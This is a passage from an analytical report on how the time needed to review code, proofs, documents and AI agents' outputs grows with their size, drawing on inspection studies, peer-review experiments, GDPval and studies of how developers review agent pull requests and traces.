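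The rise is also uncertain. It appears mainly between small and mid-sized repositories. Below 1,500 code files the factor was 1.67, and above that it was 0.97, with a range that included both a substantial rise and a substantial fall. Farrag's program also missed many references. In a validation sample of 600 comments, it found about 59 percent of the references in comments on agents' pull requests and 39 percent of those in comments on other pull requests. After a correction for these errors, the factor was 1.22 and the range included the possibility of no rise. Larger repositories also contain more functions worth recommending, so reviewers may name more of them without doing more checking.

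Farrag compared repositories of different sizes, not changes of different sizes. The results suggest that each review comment is slightly more likely to involve outside code if the repository is large, but they don't show whether the number of outside places to check grows faster than the change.

### Leaving a fixed number of defects

The number of defects that remain after review can push costs up even if the parts of an artifact have nothing to do with each other. The simple model of the discount change leads to a general formula for this cost. In it, a reviewer who spends *t* minutes on each line finds any given defect with probability 1 − e^(−*t*/*τ*), where *τ* is larger for defects that are harder to see. For an artifact with *n* lines and *d* defects per line, leaving *R* defects on average takes:

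time = *n* × *τ* × ln(*dn*/*R*)

The leading factor *n* comes from reading, which takes effort proportional to size. The logarithm accounts for the extra effort of reaching the higher yield that a larger artifact needs.

At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer spends 0.3 minutes on each line. If a review at that rate finds 60 percent of the defects, *τ* is 0.3/ln(2.5), or about 0.33 minutes. The table assumes 20 defects per thousand lines, fewer than in the earlier discount example, and a stricter target of half a defect left on average. If misses are random, a review that meets this target has about a 60 percent chance of leaving no defects.

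| Size | Defects present | Time for a 60 percent yield | Yield needed to leave half a defect | Time needed to leave half a defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 lines | 4 | 1 hour | 87.5 percent | 2.3 hours |
| 2,000 lines | 40 | 10 hours | 98.75 percent | 48 hours |
| 20,000 lines | 400 | 100 hours | 99.875 percent | 730 hours |

These figures illustrate the formula and aren't measurements. None of the review studies timed people trying to keep missed defects to a fixed number, and the yields they recorded for a single reader were far below 99 percent.

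The time grows about 21-fold between 200 and 2,000 lines, an exponent of 1.3, and about 15-fold between 2,000 and 20,000, an exponent of 1.2. The exponent at any size is 1 + 1/ln(*dn*/*R*), which falls towards 1 as the artifact grows but never reaches it. Cutting the target tenfold, to 0.05 defects, adds 0.75 minutes per line at any size, or 25 hours for 2,000 lines.

Two changes to the assumptions lower the exponent. If the owner accepts more missed defects in a larger program, say one for every thousand lines, then *dn*/*R* is constant and review time grows linearly with length. If larger artifacts have fewer defects per line, the logarithm grows more slowly. If the number of defects grows as length to the power 0.59, the median exponent from the KOffice study, the 2,000-line artifact would contain about 16 defects instead of 40, and the review would take 38 hours instead of 48. That is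 still more than 16 times as long as reviewing 200 lines.

### Defects that are hard to see

The exponential formula assumes that every defect is equally easy to find. Suppose instead that a fifth of the defects take ten times as long to find as the rest, and that a reviewer reading at 200 lines an hour still finds 60 percent overall. Leaving an average of half a defect in 200 lines then takes four hours instead of 2.3. Leaving the same average in 2,000 lines takes about 218 hours instead of 48, so the exponent relating time to length rises from 1.3 to 1.7. The 2,000 lines contain eight hard defects, and the reviewer spends most of the time rereading code for them after finding practically all the easy ones.

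A reviewer who timed only the first hour couldn't tell these two cases apart, because both start with a 60 percent yield. It is therefore risky to estimate the effort of a very thorough review from ordinary reviews, and the estimate will usually be too low. Spread-out defects are likely to be among the hard ones.

For some defects, extra reading time may not help. A reviewer who doesn't know that the shop's refund code exists could study the checkout all week without noticing the mismatch. Suppose a particular reviewer can't find 5 percent of defects, however long they read. An artifact of 500 lines contains ten defects, so on average this reviewer will miss half a defect. Beyond that size, no amount of reading by this person can meet the target. The team would need another reviewer with different knowledge, or a different method, such as testing. The small overlap between reviewers' finds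 in the Lucent compiler experiment suggests that different people notice different defects.

### Proofs that grow with the square of the statement

In formal verification, people write a precise statement of what a program should do and a proof that the program does it, and a computer checks each step of the proof. This comes closer to checking everything than any ordinary review does, so it gives some idea of how much effort checking everything takes.

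Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification*, found a consistent quadratic relationship between the size of a formal statement and the size of its proof. The study, described in full in Matichuk's *Automation for Proof Engineering* (2018), covers 15,018 lemmas, or intermediate results, and more than 215,000 lines of proof from six software projects. Four were parts of the verification of seL4, a small operating system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware). The other two came from the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public collection.

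The researchers measured a statement by the number of distinct concepts, such as functions and data types, that someone has to define to write it down. They measured a proof by its number of lines, including the proofs of all the project's lemmas it depends on. A quadratic curve relating proof size to statement size explained between 15 and 85 percent of the variation in proof size, depending on the project. The 15 percent came from a project in which many lemmas mentioned the kernel's entire specification but proved something much more general. When the researchers counted only concepts whose definitions the proof actually used, the range rose to 69 to 94 percent. Nobody can calculate that measure until the proof is finished, so it helps explain proof size but can't be used to predict it.

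In the project with the best fit, doubling a statement from 400 concepts to 800 raises the fitted length of the proof from about 5,300 lines to 24,300. Matichuk cites earlier research in which the effort of writing proofs, in person-weeks, grew in proportion to their length, so the effort probably also grows with the square of the statement's size.

The fit looks stronger than it is, because the lemmas in a project build on each other. A line of proof near the bottom counts towards every lemma above it, so the 15,018 data points overlap heavily. The pattern is also far from universal. In *Mining the Archive of Formal Proofs*, Blanchette, Haslbeck and colleagues ran the same analysis on all 215 entries then in the archive, most of them from computer science. In about half of the entries, the curve explained less than 50 percent of the variation or there was too little data to fit one. The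 best fits were mainly in software verification, but even there the coefficient on the squared term ranged from 0.07 to 21.29, so a team could not use one project's curve to estimate the size of the next project's proof.

Matichuk attributes the square to the need to show that each of *n* properties holds throughout *k* lines of code, which takes about *n* × *k* lines of proof. Many of the properties are invariants, conditions that must stay true whatever the program does. In the kernel, the features share data, and each one has to preserve every invariant. If a program ten times as long also has ten times as many invariants, its proof is about 100 times as long. The number of rules times the number of files in the shop is the same kind of product, but here the number of rules grows with the program.

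microkerneldude's *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a blog post about verified operating systems, makes the same argument and adds a remedy. If proof effort grows with the square of a specification's size, then dividing the system into ten independent modules cuts each module's proof to a hundredth and the total to a tenth. If the modules stay the same size as the system grows, the total grows in proportion to the number of modules, just as splitting a review into sessions keeps its cost linear. The post warns that the modules' specifications usually add up to more than the original one, and that someone still has to prove that the modules work together. It also doubts that the remedy would help with seL4, a kernel in which "almost everything is connected to everything else".

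According to the post, the original seL4 proof had 165,000 lines for 8,500 lines of code and took 11 person-years, not counting reusable libraries. That is about 20,000 hours at COCOMO II's 152 working hours a month, while one person reading the code at 200 lines an hour would have finished in about 43 hours.

The 20,000 hours went into writing an argument so detailed that a computer could check it. A competent reviewer skips most of those details, so a human review of seL4 need not have taken as long. A proof also doesn't do everything a review does. As the seL4 project warns, proofs establish exactly what people have stated, which may not be what they meant, so somebody still has to read the statement. The quadratic curve relates proof size to statement size within a project, and no one has shown that a reviewer's time follows it.

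A human reviewer's work also grows with the product of properties and lines, though, if they try to check every rule everywhere. Suppose the shop has a rule that an order can have only one discount code. If just one file can attach codes to orders, the reviewer checks the rule only in that file, however large the shop's code becomes. If 40 files can do it, the reviewer has to check all 40, and go through them again for each new rule about orders.

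## Do documents behave like code?

Reviewers of engineering documents, like reviewers of code, record fewer defects per page when they have more pages to cover. Nobody has shown that reviewers find a smaller share of the defects in longer documents, because the researchers who planted known errors in documents did not vary the length. Documents differ from code mainly in how much checking takes place outside the text. For a report that relies on cited sources, review effort probably depends more on the number of claims than the number of pages.

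### 203 inspections at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs uncrewed planetary missions for NASA, adopted Fagan's inspections in 1987. *An Analysis of Defect Densities Found During Software Inspections* (Kelly, Sherif and Hops, 1990) reports on 203 inspections from the first three years. Only 34 covered code, and the rest covered requirements, designs and test documents, so the researchers measured size in pages of about 38 lines.

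On average, five people inspected 35 pages and found 17 defects, four of them major, meaning they could make the system fail or miss a requirement. The work took 27.7 staff hours. Each defect took about 1.1 hours to find and another half hour to fix and check. The team therefore spent about 19 staff hours finding defects, or roughly six minutes per page for each person.

In Kelly and colleagues' data from JPL, reviewers found fewer defects per page as the number of pages rose. But JPL limited meetings to two hours, so teams with more pages had less time for each one. Size and speed rose almost in step, so the data can't show whether a long document is harder to review than a short one at the same speed. Dividing defects by pages also tends to produce a falling curve by itself, as El Emam and colleagues showed for program modules. Kelly and colleagues concluded that more pages reduce the number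 of defects found, but their graph shows defects per page, and the total may have stayed level or risen.

The mix of documents complicates the curve further. Kelly and colleagues fitted the density for each type of development inspection with

defects per page = 3.19 × e^(−0.61*x*)

where *x* is 1 for requirements, 2 for architectural designs, 3 for detailed designs and 4 for code. This gives 1.7 defects per page for requirements and 0.28 for code, a sixfold difference. If teams inspected requirements in smaller batches than code, density would fall with size even if size had no effect. The figure for code is about seven defects per thousand lines, assuming 38 lines to a page, which matches the average in the Lucent code reviews.

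### Retesting the page limits

NASA turned results like these into planning rules. Its inspection standard (NASA, 2013) suggests meetings of about two hours, covering at most 15 pages an hour for plans and software requirements, 20 for designs and test documents, and 10 for code. At these fixed rates, meeting time grows in proportion to length, and a 300-page requirements document would need ten meetings.

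The original rules from the 1990s also had lower limits. Mastrofini, Diep and colleagues (2011), in *Inspections for Systems and Software*, give ranges of 10 to 30 pages for requirements and 20 to 40 for test plans. They give a lower limit because a team that covers too few pages misses how the parts relate. Splitting a code change carries the same risk.

Shull and Seaman (2008), in *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters*, tested the rules on records of 2,529 inspections from 81 projects at five NASA centres. Many records lacked some of the measurements, so each comparison covers only part of the data.

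| Rule | Average defects found when teams followed it | Average defects found when they didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Page rate, before 1995 | 15.6 (115 inspections) | 7.4 (355 inspections) |
| Page rate, 1995 onwards | 4.4 (23 inspections) | 4.1 (134 inspections) |
| Team size, all years | 14.0 (276 inspections) | 7.0 (445 inspections) |
| Meeting under two hours, all years | 7.1 (644 inspections) | 23.6 (36 inspections) |

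Before 1995, teams that kept to the recommended page rate found twice as many defects per inspection as teams that didn't. From 1995 onwards the two groups found almost the same number, but so few teams kept to the rate that a moderate benefit could have gone unnoticed. The averages also don't account for how much material each team had. A team could miss the recommended rate by covering too few pages, and a short document has few defects to find.

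Shull and Seaman then compared defects per page and per hour across all years combined. Teams that kept to the page rate found more defects per page but spent more hours and found fewer defects per hour. Diminishing returns from slower reading would explain this, but so might the time teams spend on each defect they find, as in the PSP data.

Teams that met for longer than two hours found more than three times as many defects as teams that kept to the limit, but they may have had more material or worse documents. Some records also combined several meetings into one, and some centres entered person-hours instead of the length of the meeting. Shull and Seaman corrected these errors where they could and discarded meeting lengths above four hours. The remaining 36 long inspections are poor evidence for or against a two-hour limit. Teams of the recommended size found more defects in total but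 fewer per page, probably because larger documents got larger teams.

Mastrofini and colleagues, who used the same database, concluded that the rules still predict which inspections find the most defects. But three-quarters of the inspections with a recorded page rate date from before 1995, so older projects dominate that result. Shull, Seaman and Diep (2012), in *Analyzing inspection data for heuristic effectiveness*, tested planning rules from the same period at an unnamed government organisation and found no significant difference in effectiveness or efficiency for most of them. *Evaluating Heuristics for Planning Effective and Efficient Inspections*, a further analysis of NASA's data, supports raising the recommended page rate, with the caveat that planners have to choose between finding more defects and finding them efficiently.

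In its 2013 standard, NASA nevertheless states that teams become dramatically less effective at higher page rates, citing a 1992 study by Kelly and a 2012 study by Shull. The page rate may have been an exception to the 2012 result, but the 2008 figures for newer projects don't support such a strong claim. As with the Lucent specifications and designs, nobody knew how many defects the NASA documents contained, so we can't work out yield from these studies.

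### Referees and planted errors

Researchers have measured yield more directly for journal articles by planting errors in a manuscript and sending it to reviewers. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, analysed a trial with 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal, some of whom received training in reviewing. Each of three papers contained nine major and five minor planted errors. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article critical of peer review, between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each paper and spotted an average of 2.6 to 3.0 of the major errors, a yield of 29 to 33 percent.

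Trained reviewers spent an average of 117 minutes on each paper and untrained ones 109, with a standard deviation of about 70 minutes, according to the systematic review *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*. The trial compared kinds of training, not lengths of paper, so it can't show whether referees miss a larger share of the errors in longer manuscripts. Referees did similarly poorly in the other experiments with planted errors that *Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing* describes, where none found every error and some found none.

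These yields are low partly because some referees stop once they have found enough to reject a paper. Richard Smith, a former editor of the BMJ, reported sending a paper with eight planted errors to 300 reviewers, none of whom found more than five. One of them later explained in a letter to Times Higher Education that the paper had seemed beyond saving, so the reviewer had listed three fatal flaws and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted fuller comments.

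This makes rejecting a bad document much faster than accepting a good one. Suppose a manuscript has one fatal flaw every five pages, and the referee recognises each one on reaching it. A referee who stops at the third flaw will read about 15 pages, whether the manuscript has 20 pages or 200. To accept a manuscript, the referee has to read all of it. The time spent on bad documents may therefore barely grow with length, even if the time needed to approve good ones grows in proportion.

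Overlap between referees gives another estimate of yield, without planted errors. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, split the reviews of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals into single criticisms. A second human referee raised about 26 percent of the points in the first one's review. The average review contained 8.8 points, so the method for two independent reviews suggests that there were about 34 points to raise (8.8 ÷ 0.258) and that each referee raised about a quarter of them. This estimate is close to the yield for planted errors, but it is rough, because some of the points were mistaken and editors may choose referees with different expertise, who notice different things. Three referees working independently at this rate would together raise about 59 percent of the points.

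### What reviewers look for in a document

Code usually passes some mechanical checks before anyone reads it, but a report can't be run to see whether it is true. NASA's standard gives proof that code compiles without errors as an example of a condition for starting an inspection. For a document, its only examples are a spell-check and a quick look by the moderator.

Documents also have different kinds of defects from code. Shull, Feldman and colleagues (2007), in *Full Life-Cycle Defect Management Assessment*, collected data on 1,334 NASA inspections and found that categories suited to code, such as faulty logic or badly handled data, did not help with requirements and test plans. For requirements, they used categories that include clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. The effort of finding defects depends on different things in code and in documents.

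| Kind of defect | Example in a report for the online shop | What the effort depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear wording | A reader can't tell which customers qualify for a refund | Number of pages |
| False statement | The report gives the wrong legal deadline for refunds | Number of claims, and how hard each is to look up |
| Omission | The report leaves out a country where the shop sells | Number of topics the report should cover |
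| Contradiction | The summary and a later chapter give different deadlines | Number of statements about the same thing |

The effort of finding omissions depends least on length. To notice a missing topic, a reviewer has to know from elsewhere what the report should contain. If the shop sells in 12 countries, the reviewer has 12 to look for whether the report has five pages or 50. The reviewer still has to search the whole report to be sure a country is missing, but searching is much quicker than careful reading.

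Contradictions in a document resemble mismatched files in a program, and reviewers can catch them in a similar way. For example, a reviewer can list each deadline when it first appears and check later mentions against the list.

Contracts and spreadsheets show even more clearly why page counts mislead. When a contract's definition of a term changes, the reviewer has to check every clause that uses the term, so one change on the first page may mean checking 40 clauses. In a spreadsheet, 1,000 rows of different formulas need 1,000 checks, while one formula copied down the same number of rows needs one careful check and a quick test that every copy matches.

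### The time to check one claim

Few published studies time people checking AI-written reports claim by claim. In GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, experts compare whole pieces of work. The closest measurement comes from Kim and colleagues, in whose study 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of papers in their own subfields, or about 9.5 minutes per criticism. The criticisms came from human referees and three AI models. The scientists decided whether each one was correct, then whether it mattered and had enough evidence behind it, and wrote comments.

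These figures come to 36 criticisms and 5.7 hours per paper. The average main text had about 8,800 words, which takes 44 minutes to read at 200 words a minute. Even if the 5.7 hours include one full reading, almost seven-eighths of the time was spent on individual criticisms.

The 9.5 minutes is only a rough guide, because checking a criticism of a paper differs from checking a factual claim in a report. Finding one number in a short source may take two minutes, while checking a claim that summarises a 300-page court judgment could take an afternoon. The scientists also made up to three judgements about each criticism, whereas someone checking a citation may need to make only one.

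### A 20-page report with 60 citations

Suppose the shop's owner asks an AI agent for a 20-page report on the rules for discounts and refunds in the countries where the shop sells. The report has 60 citations, each to a different source. If a page holds 450 words and the reviewer reads 200 words a minute, reading takes 2.25 minutes a page. With 9.5 minutes for each citation, the total time in minutes is

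time = 2.25 × pages + 9.5 × citations

| Report | Reading | Checking citations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pages, 60 citations | 45 minutes | 9.5 hours | 10.3 hours |
| 40 pages, 60 citations | 1.5 hours | 9.5 hours | 11 hours |
| 20 pages, 120 citations | 45 minutes | 19 hours | 19.8 hours |
| 200 pages, 600 citations | 7.5 hours | 95 hours | 102.5 hours |

Doubling the pages adds 7 percent to the total review time, while doubling the citations almost doubles it. In about 110 minutes, the time a BMJ referee spent on a paper, a reviewer could read the 20-page report once and check about seven of its 60 citations.

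The total checking time grows more slowly if several citations share a source. Suppose that six of the 9.5 minutes per citation are spent opening the source and finding the relevant passage, and 3.5 comparing it with the claim. If the 60 citations point to only 20 sources, and each source has to be opened and navigated only once, checking them takes 5.5 hours instead of 9.5. A report with ten times as many citations to the same 20 sources takes 37 hours, about 6.7 times as long, so the exponent is 0.83. If every new chapter needs new sources, the exponent returns to 1.

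Claims without citations can take longer to check than everything else in the report combined. If the report makes another 60 factual claims without giving a source, and the reviewer needs 20 minutes to find and read a source for each, checking them adds 20 hours. A reviewer who counted only citations would estimate about a third of the time the whole report takes to check.

Here too, review time grows faster than length if the number of errors left behind has to stay the same. Suppose one citation in 20 doesn't support its claim, and a check catches 90 percent of these. The reviewer would miss an average of 0.3 of the three bad citations in the report with 60, and three of the 30 in the report with 600. To get the longer report down to 0.3, a second person would have to check all 600 again and catch 90 percent of what the first missed. The two checks would take 190 hours, 20 times as long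 as for the shorter report, for 10 times as many citations, which is an exponent of 1.3.

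## How much review do the outputs of AI agents get, and how much do they need?

Checking every citation in an agent's 20-page report would take about ten hours, and people who use agents seldom review the results that thoroughly. In public code repositories, agents' changes get less discussion than people's. In two controlled experiments on small pieces of agent work, participants missed 46 and 61 percent of the errors. Nobody seems to have measured how these figures change as the work gets longer.

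### How large agents' changes are

Much of the research uses AIDev, a public collection of pull requests that coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Devin opened on GitHub, mostly in 2025. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) analyses 33,707 of them from 2,807 repositories and breaks down about 6,700 by size.

| Quarter of pull requests | Lines changed | Reading time at 200 lines an hour |
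|---|---|---|
| Smallest | Under 51 | Under 15 minutes |
| Second | 51 to 124 | 15 to 37 minutes |
| Third | 124 to 324 | 37 to 97 minutes |
| Largest | Over 324 | Over 97 minutes |

The 200-line discount change would fall in the third quarter. The agents' changes are larger than the human changes in the earlier studies, which had a median of 22 lines across 100 GitHub projects and 34 at Mozilla, but the projects and years differ. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) notes that studies disagree about how the size of agents' changes compares with that of human ones.

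One person could read most of these changes in one sitting. But leading agents now succeed about half the time on tasks that take skilled people a working week, so pull requests from 2025 are a poor guide to how people review the largest outputs.

Maintainers also merge larger agent changes less often. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) reports this pattern even after controlling for which agent wrote the changes and how much reviewers engaged. Farrag cites an analysis by Destefanis and colleagues (2026) of the chance of merging and friction during review, in which larger changes did worse whichever agent wrote them. Larger changes may contain more mistakes. But in another study Farrag cites, one of the main reasons for rejection was that reviewers abandoned the pull request, so some maintainers may be avoiding the effort of reviewing large changes by never reviewing them. If so,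 the records of merged large changes come disproportionately from those that were easy to review.

### Who reviews them

According to Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026), a single developer read the agent's code, fixed it and merged it in 78.9 percent of the pull requests in a dataset from May to July 2025. The share rises to nearly nine in ten if it includes cases where one person reviewed the code without changing it. Group review was rare in projects of every size.

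When only one person reviews an agent's change, it is often the person who asked for it. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026), 77.5 percent of the merged agent pull requests were merged by the user who had submitted them, compared with 57.6 percent of the human ones. Agarwal and colleagues found that the developer who had invoked the agent was the only reviewer for 40.1 percent of agents' pull requests, while 21.5 percent of human changes had no independent reviewer. Someone who wrote the request already knows what the change is for, so they spend less time building context than other reviewers do. But they may also overlook an ambiguity in the request that led the agent to make a mistake.

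It is unclear how much these developers do. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 364 merged agent pull requests. In 79.1 percent, the researchers saw no exchange of feedback and no corrections by a reviewer. Reviewers had added their own corrections in only 7.7 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that most developers fix the agent's code before merging it. The two studies may have counted different things, or developers may make most of their fixes before they open the pull request.

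It is hard to tell from pull request records how much review Codex's code gets. Reviewers visibly intervened in one of its 167 merged pull requests, compared with 29 of Copilot's 49. Dao and colleagues found that developers merged 28.3 percent of agents' pull requests within a minute of opening them, and by their figures about 98 percent of these came from Codex. The median change merged this quickly had 68 lines, which take about 20 minutes to read at 200 lines an hour, so any careful reading must have happened before the pull request was opened. The timestamps would be the same whether a developer had studied the code in the agent's own app or had not looked at it.

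Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent pull requests without any human review fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 to about 14 percent by early 2026, roughly the rate for human changes. They cite another study in which individual reviewers became less careful over time, approving more and commenting less. Both findings could be right if more changes now get a reviewer but each reviewer looks less closely. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that whether agents' changes get more or less independent review than human ones depends on whether the developer who invoked the agent counts as an independent reviewer.

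### Comments and merge times

Most pull request studies estimate effort by counting comments or measuring the time to merge. Dao and colleagues counted the reviews and comments on each pull request, including those from automated tools, and found that the total had a correlation of about 0.6 with size. Kudrjavets and colleagues found a much weaker correlation, 0.26, between size and time to merge for human changes.

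Dao and colleagues then tried to predict which pull requests would be in the top fifth by amount of discussion. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, predictions from size alone scored 0.93 on newer pull requests but only 0.65 on repositories that the model had not seen during training. The relation between size and discussion therefore seems to differ considerably between projects. The correlation of 0.6 also does not show how steeply discussion grows with size.

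*Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2026) tests models that use only what a maintainer can see when a pull request opens, such as its description, size and file types. The models predicted acceptance well, with an F1 score above 0.95 (a measure that combines false alarms and misses), but explained comment counts and merge times only modestly. The researchers suspect that these depend more on reviewers' availability and team habits than on the change itself.

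Maintainers accept most pull requests, so the high score for predicting acceptance is less impressive than it looks. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) covers 9,428 agent pull requests in 489 Python repositories. Maintainers merged 77 percent of them, and a program that always predicted acceptance would score 0.87 on that sample.

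Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' pull requests get less discussion than human ones, both in total and per line changed. This suggests that they get less attention, but comments are only a rough measure of attention, because a long review that finds nothing wrong may leave none. In a study that Farrag cites, neither the median agent pull request nor the median human one had any inline comments.

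In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, each additional reviewer comment was associated with 2.7 percent higher odds of merging for human changes and 2.8 percent lower odds for agents' changes. A comment on a human change may be part of a conversation that improves the code, while a comment on an agent's change may be a sign that the reviewer is about to give up.

Even a perfect record of reviewers' attention would not show how much time they needed, because the number of defects in the changes was unknown in all of these studies.

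### Do agents' merged changes cause more bugs?

If thin review let many more defects through, agents' merged changes should cause more bugs later. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared how often 2,275 merged agent pull requests and 2,275 merged human ones introduced bugs. The agents' changes were about as likely or less likely to do so, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The two groups also differed little in practical terms in size, discussion and time to merge.

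This is somewhat reassuring about the small changes that agents made in 2025. But the agents mainly did repetitive, well-structured work, which probably needed less review than the average human change. Data collection ended in November 2025, and Codex, which made about two-thirds of the agent pull requests, had been available only since May. The comparison would therefore miss bugs that take a year to surface.

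### Professional work: 109 minutes of review for a day's task

The best data on how long experts take to review professional work come from OpenAI's *GDPval* benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals in 44 occupations turned their own work into tasks, with deliverables such as documents, spreadsheets, slides and design files. Experts in the same occupation graded the results for 220 of the tasks. Each grader saw the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, ranked the deliverables and justified the ranking in writing.

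A professional needs an average of 404 minutes to do one of these tasks, according to the task writers' estimates, which other experts checked. The first time experts graded a given task, they took an average of 109 minutes, as logged by software, or 27 percent as long as the work. A separate summary of the same 220 tasks gives an average length of 9.5 hours, which would lower the share to 19 percent.

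The 109 minutes isn't quite the time needed to review one agent's output. Grading was slower because graders read several deliverables, had to learn about a job that someone else had set, and wrote explanations. But they could compare the AI's version with a professional's, which a manager who receives only the agent's spreadsheet can't do. They also only had to decide which version was better, not find every error.

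Despite all this effort, two experts agreed only 71 percent of the time. If one of two deliverables were always better and graders made independent mistakes, that rate would mean that each grader picked the better one about 82 percent of the time. Some disagreement probably reflects taste, since graders also weighed style and formatting. Other experts re-examined GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the human version. They preferred GPT-5's version in about 23 percent of their ratings and called it catastrophic in about 3 percent.

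Patwardhan and colleagues used these times to work out when an AI model saves an expert time. Suppose the expert asks the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if it falls short:

expected time = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

Here *M* is the time the model takes, *R* the review time, *H* the time to do the task by hand, and *w* the share of tasks on which the model's work beats the professional's. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and beat the professional on 39 percent of tasks. With 109 minutes for review and 404 for doing the task by hand, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes, which is 1.12 times as fast as working unaided. If reviewing took no time, it would be 1.6 times as fast.

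The approach saves time only if the win rate *w* is greater than (*M* + *R*) ÷ *H*, which is about 28 percent here. GPT-4o had a win rate of 12.5 percent and made experts slower. These win rates are for 2025 models and are out of date, but the threshold depends almost entirely on how long review takes compared with doing the task.

The formula is too pessimistic because it counts any deliverable that doesn't beat the professional's as a failure, while the most common verdict on GPT-5's losing work was acceptable but weaker. It also assumes that the reviewer always recognises inadequate work, which is too optimistic. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

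### What an average conceals

The 220 tasks range from half an hour to 100 hours, so they could be used to measure how review time grows with task length. Patwardhan and colleagues report that win rates are highest for tasks under two hours and fall steadily after that. For review time they give only an average, which very different patterns of growth could produce.

| Length of task | Review time, if every task takes the same | Review time, if proportional to task length |
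|---|---|---|
| 2.4 hours (lower quartile) | 109 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 5 hours (median) | 109 minutes | 57 minutes |
| 10 hours (upper quartile) | 109 minutes | 115 minutes |
| 100 hours (longest) | 109 minutes | 19 hours |

Both patterns average 109 minutes over the 220 tasks, given the mean task length of 9.5 hours. The scaling exponent is 0 in the middle column and 1 in the last. The real exponent is probably somewhere in between, since it's hard to imagine many graders spending 19 hours on one comparison. OpenAI logged the grading times and has an estimated length for every task, so a simple regression would give the exponent for time spent, but it would not show whether graders judged long deliverables as accurately as short ones.

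### Errors that pass the tests

Experiments with known errors come closer to measuring how much review the outputs need. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In each task, the agent wrote one function, such as one that calculates a member's running total from approved, refunded and cancelled charges. The researchers controlled the agent's output so that two functions were correct, two contained an error that the automatic checks caught, and two contained a silent defect, which the checks missed. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

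Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 percent. The rate ranged from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on the billing task. Advanced programmers fixed 57 percent and beginners 17 percent, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

| | Defect fixed | Defect missed |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on the task | 10.8 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
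| Share of time without typing | 62 percent | 43 percent |
| Average self-rated thoroughness, out of 5 | 4.1 | 3.5 |

People who fixed the defect spent almost twice as long, but that includes the time it took to fix it, a weakness this comparison shares with the Personal Software Process data. The longer pauses in typing suggest that some of the extra time went into reading and thinking, though people could also have paused while waiting for the agent to rewrite its code.

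Differences between people explain only part of the gap. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they succeeded. People seem to know when they are checking more carefully than usual, but they are much worse at judging whether they have checked enough. Participants rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, so reviewers who stop when they feel confident will often stop too early.

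Feedback may help people fix silent defects. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects fixed rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second, though practice could account for some of this. Average confidence barely changed.

An obvious failure also seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failed checks, and one of 11 when a correct solution came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the true difference may be much smaller. The pattern matches what the researchers heard in interviews with 12 regular users of AI. "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," one said. If the pattern holds, reviewers may become less alert as agents improve and failures become rarer. They might also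 become less alert while reviewing one long artifact that is mostly correct, though nobody has tested this.

### Following the agent's steps

A reviewer can also see how an agent reached its result by reading its trace, a record of its actions and explanations. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well this works for an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all from a large technology firm.

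In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once and could step in at any time. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 final answers were wrong. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. Another participant asked for a pizza, and the order also included garlic puffs and fries.

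The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished run. Participants recognised 39 percent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 percent with a text summary linked to screenshots, and 65 percent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each design came with different tasks, so the ranking is uncertain. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable, and the flowchart drew the most attention to the process.

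In the third study, the researchers built the list of requirements and assumptions into the trace and compared this version with the standard trace. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong, with a soft limit of five minutes per answer. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages and averages.

| | Standard trace | Redesigned trace |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
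| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

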